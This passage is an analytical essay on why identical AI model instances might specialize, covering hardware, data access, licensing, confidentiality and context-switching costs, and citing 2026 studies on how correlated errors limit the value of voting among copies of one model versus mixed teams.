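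Location, data access and legal permission can also give AI systems a reason to specialize. An instance on a hospital's own computers may receive scans immediately, while an instance in another country waits for each file. An instance that can't see patients' histories may make only 2 sound diagnoses a day instead of 4. If a regulator has approved only one of two instances to diagnose, the other can't make a legally valid diagnosis, however skilled it is.

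In each of these cases, instances with the same weights do different work. The advantage comes from the computer, the place or the license, since an operator can load any checkpoint onto the machine with more memory. Someone who owned both machines could assign the jobs directly, while two separate owners would trade only if something prevented either from acquiring what the other had.

### One job at a time

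One of the human constraints Gietelink Oldenziel listed is that a brain can't work on law and medicine at the same time. The same is true of an instance of an AI system, so even a system that can do every job has to divide tasks among its instances. If a company can afford only 1,000 instances and demand for diagnoses rises, it has to move some of them from legal work to medicine.

How long an instance should stay with one kind of work also depends on the time lost in switching, which Smith gave as a reason for dividing labor. Suppose an instance needs 60 seconds to process a client's file and 5 seconds to answer each question about it. One instance can answer 20 questions in 160 seconds of computing time. If 20 fresh instances each process the file to answer one question, they use 1,300 seconds. The operator should therefore send questions about a client to an instance that already has the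 file in its context, unless the operator can save and reuse the results of the processing.

This is a reason to divide work by client or case rather than by profession, but it lasts only while the file remains useful. The instances don't need to differ in skill, and one company can own them all.

### Confidentiality and limited access

Suppose one company is buying another, and two instances of the same checkpoint advise the two sides. The buyer would pay up to $120 million, and the seller would accept as little as $80 million. If the buyer's instance learned the seller's limit, it could offer $81 million. Each client will therefore insist that its instance share nothing with the other. The instances are equally skilled but have different tasks and local knowledge.

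Of these causes, confidentiality also comes closest to requiring different owners. The seller may not trust one supplier to keep the two instances apart, and may prefer a supplier with no connection to the buyer. Conflict-of-interest rules often stop one law firm from representing both sides for a similar reason. Technical barriers and outside audits could perhaps win the seller's trust, in which case one owner would be enough.

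Limited access also gives identical instances something to learn from each other. In a preprint on groups of AI agents, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, sets out when conversation can add information. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $X_{\text{shared}}$ the evidence that every agent sees, and $X_1, \ldots, X_K$ the evidence that each agent sees alone. If

$$I(Y; X_1, \ldots, X_K \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0$$

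the private evidence reveals nothing about the answer beyond what everyone already sees. In that case, no conversation can add information about the answer either. The agents compute their messages from the evidence they have and from random choices, and neither step brings in new facts. A conversation may still help by giving them more time to reason, but a single agent could spend the same computing power reasoning alone.

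When the private evidence does matter, it may be useless until someone combines it. Suppose three directors each vote by tossing a coin, and each of three instances sees one vote. The instances need to work out whether the number of yes votes is odd. Anyone who knows only two of the votes still has a 50% chance of guessing wrong, so answering with certainty takes all three.

Agents may fail to combine evidence even when they are free to talk. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested an open-weight model on Hidden Profile, a task that splits the evidence among agents. Debate did better than a vote among agents with a smaller computing budget, but worse than a control in which the messages had the wrong content, and worse than picking among the four options at random. So an owner probably does better to put all the evidence into one context if no rule forbids it.

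### Copies that share the same errors

Another reason to keep systems different is that they can catch one another's mistakes. In an interview, Patel asked Sutskever how much anyone would gain from copies of Sutskever, since some people expect a million of them on a server to produce superintelligence quickly. Sutskever said he didn't know, but expected diminishing returns because "you want people who think differently rather than the same".

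A short calculation shows how fast returns can diminish. Suppose that $N$ answers have errors of the same typical size, with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

Adding answers shrinks the second term but not the first. The group is therefore only as good as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

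independent answers. If $\rho$ is 0.5, ten answers are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a million are worth no more than 2.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open-weight models for rough estimates of quantities to see how closely real errors agree. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions and measured each error in powers of ten. The correlation between errors was 0.906 for two answers from the same model and 0.591 for answers from different models. Averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the model had been equally likely to guess too high or too low on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

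Other researchers have measured shared errors in forecasting and in judging text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives a typical range for people. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) study panels of AI judges. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for a group of ten in each case.

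| Answers | Source | Correlation of errors | Worth of ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates from one model | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.906 | 1.1 |
| Forecasts from three companies' models | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.771 | 1.3 |
| Estimates from different models | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.591 | 1.6 |
| Verdicts from a panel of nine models | *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 0.391 | 2.2 |
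| Verdicts from a panel of ten models | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.206 | 3.5 |
| Forecasts from different people | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.1 to 0.3 | 2.7 to 5.3 |

The sources use different tasks and measures, so comparisons within a single source are the most reliable. Two sources allow such comparisons, and in both, the more varied group makes less correlated errors. Errors are less correlated among different models than among copies of one model, and less correlated still among people.

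Yes-or-no decisions give a similar result. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were correct. Repeated votes by one model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Votes by open-weight models from different families had a mean correlation of about 0.59. If each voter is right 80% of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.59, Li and Hai's simplest model implies that a majority vote will be wrong about 14% of the time, however many voters there are. If errors were independent, the majority's error rate would approach zero as more voters were added.

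Using several companies' models may help less as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. The errors of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models had different makers and designs. Accuracy itself may explain part of this, since accurate models fail mostly on questions with a very plausible wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

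The experiments can't confirm Sutskever's view that shared pre-training data makes models alike. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that shared training text, quirks of the questions and errors in the answer key would all make the models' errors coincide, although they found probable answer-key errors in only 5.5% of the questions.

Models still differ in useful ways. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to their answers. After correction for chance, the most dissimilar pairs shared errors about half as often as the most similar pairs, but still more often than chance would produce.

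### When mixed groups do better

A mixed group of models may not outperform copies of a single model, even if its errors are less correlated, because the models added for variety may be less accurate. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy, the mixed team's error was 6.6% lower than the average error of five teams, each made up of copies of one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than the best team of copies.

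*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on a legal test. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote missed an available right answer on about 14% of them. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

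Teams do slightly better when their members are chosen for making different errors as well as for accuracy. In *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026), teams of three chosen this way averaged 75.5% on seven benchmarks, compared with 74.7% for teams chosen for accuracy alone.

Mixed groups have more to offer when someone can recognize the best answer instead of counting votes. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, let AI judges pick one answer from each team and compared it with the answer of a single strong model. Let $M$ be the average quality of a mixed team's answers, $O$ the average quality of its best answer on each task, and $\mu$ the average quality of the strong model. A judge who captures a fraction $s$ of the distance from $M$ to $O$ makes the mixed team better if

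$$s > \frac{\mu - M}{O - M}$$

For example, suppose the strong model averages 70, the mixed team averages 64, and the team's best answers average 80. To beat the strong model, the judge has to close more than 6/16, or 37.5%, of the gap between the team's average and its best answers. With a team of copies, the judge has almost no difference in answers to choose between.

Over 42 tasks, the mixed team's chosen answers scored 0.810 against the strong model, where 0.5 is a tie. A team of copies scored 0.512, and the mixed team scored only 0.496 under majority voting. The mixed team's real advantage is probably smaller, because when judges who had not helped choose the answers scored them instead, the order of the results was similar but the effects shrank by 53% to 67%.

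Research may be closer to this case than to a vote, because a laboratory can test many ideas and keep the one that works. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that groups of different models produced more varied ideas than groups of one model over 20 topics. This supports Sutskever's expectation, though variety is useful only if some of the extra ideas are good.

Diversity is therefore a reason to keep some systems that differ in skill, or at least in the questions they get wrong. A company that merges five models into one is left with one set of errors and loses four possible checks on them. It may want a second model to review the merged model's diagnoses, since another copy would probably overlook the same tumors. But both models can be generalists, and one company can train and own both.

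### Running cost and limited capacity

Krier's objection about running costs applies even when learning is free. Producing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each weight the model uses, so a model that uses 70 billion weights needs about ten times as much computation as one that uses 7 billion. If both review leases equally well, an operator with millions of leases to review will prefer the smaller one. Some large models use only part of their weights for each token, which narrows the gap in computation, but the operator still has to keep all the weights in memory. A smaller model has less room for other skills, so running costs lead to models with different skills, though one company can still own them all.

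### Whether one model can imitate every specialist

Someone who accepts all this can still defend premise 5 by arguing that a sufficiently general model can imitate any specialist when asked. An operator would need only one checkpoint and could tell one instance to work as a tax lawyer and another as a radiologist.

If every instance can copy the best skills and become as productive as the best performer in each job, skill no longer gives any instance a comparative advantage. Differences in hardware, location, data or licenses still can. For example, an instance that has copied a radiologist's reasoning can't read a scan it hasn't received. Copying skills also doesn't let an instance use the same computing power for two jobs at once, or make a generalist cheaper to run than a small specialist.

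Diversity of judgement is the hardest of these reasons to assess. If one model, given different instructions, could reproduce how a thousand different researchers think, including what each notices and overlooks, a single checkpoint would supply all the variety Sutskever wants. So far, instructions seem to change models' answers much less than this would require.

In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of up to 16 agents that voted on answers. They varied the agents' underlying models, the roles assigned in their instructions (such as "expert mathematician"), or both.

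| Agents in the team | Best average accuracy at any team size |
|---|---|
| Same model, same instructions | 65.5% |
| Same model, different roles | 66.0% |
| Different models, same instructions | 71.5% |
| Different models, different roles | 76.9% |

Giving agents different roles on one model raised accuracy by only half a percentage point. Using different models raised it more, but the comparison overstates that gain because the single-model figures average three models, one of which may have been nearly as good as the mixture. When the models also differed, different roles added more than five points. Two agents that differed in both model and role scored 67.7%, compared with 65.3% for 16 identical agents.

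Other attempts to make copies think differently have had little success. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes a mathematics competition in which copies of a model received different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. The strategies were meant to make the copies' errors less alike, but they didn't improve the results. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a small gain from giving each agent its own instructions, but the gain was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of methods tested. More random sampling changed the error by about 1% at most.

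Sutskever suggested that variety could also arise when several agents work on one problem and can see what the others are trying, because each then has a reason to try something else. Identical copies could divide a search this way without imitating anyone, although they might all overlook the same approach.

Yang and colleagues' models had only 7 to 8 billion weights, and a much stronger model may be better at adopting another person's way of thinking. Researchers could test this by giving copies of one strong model different roles and measuring whether their errors become as independent as those of separately trained models.
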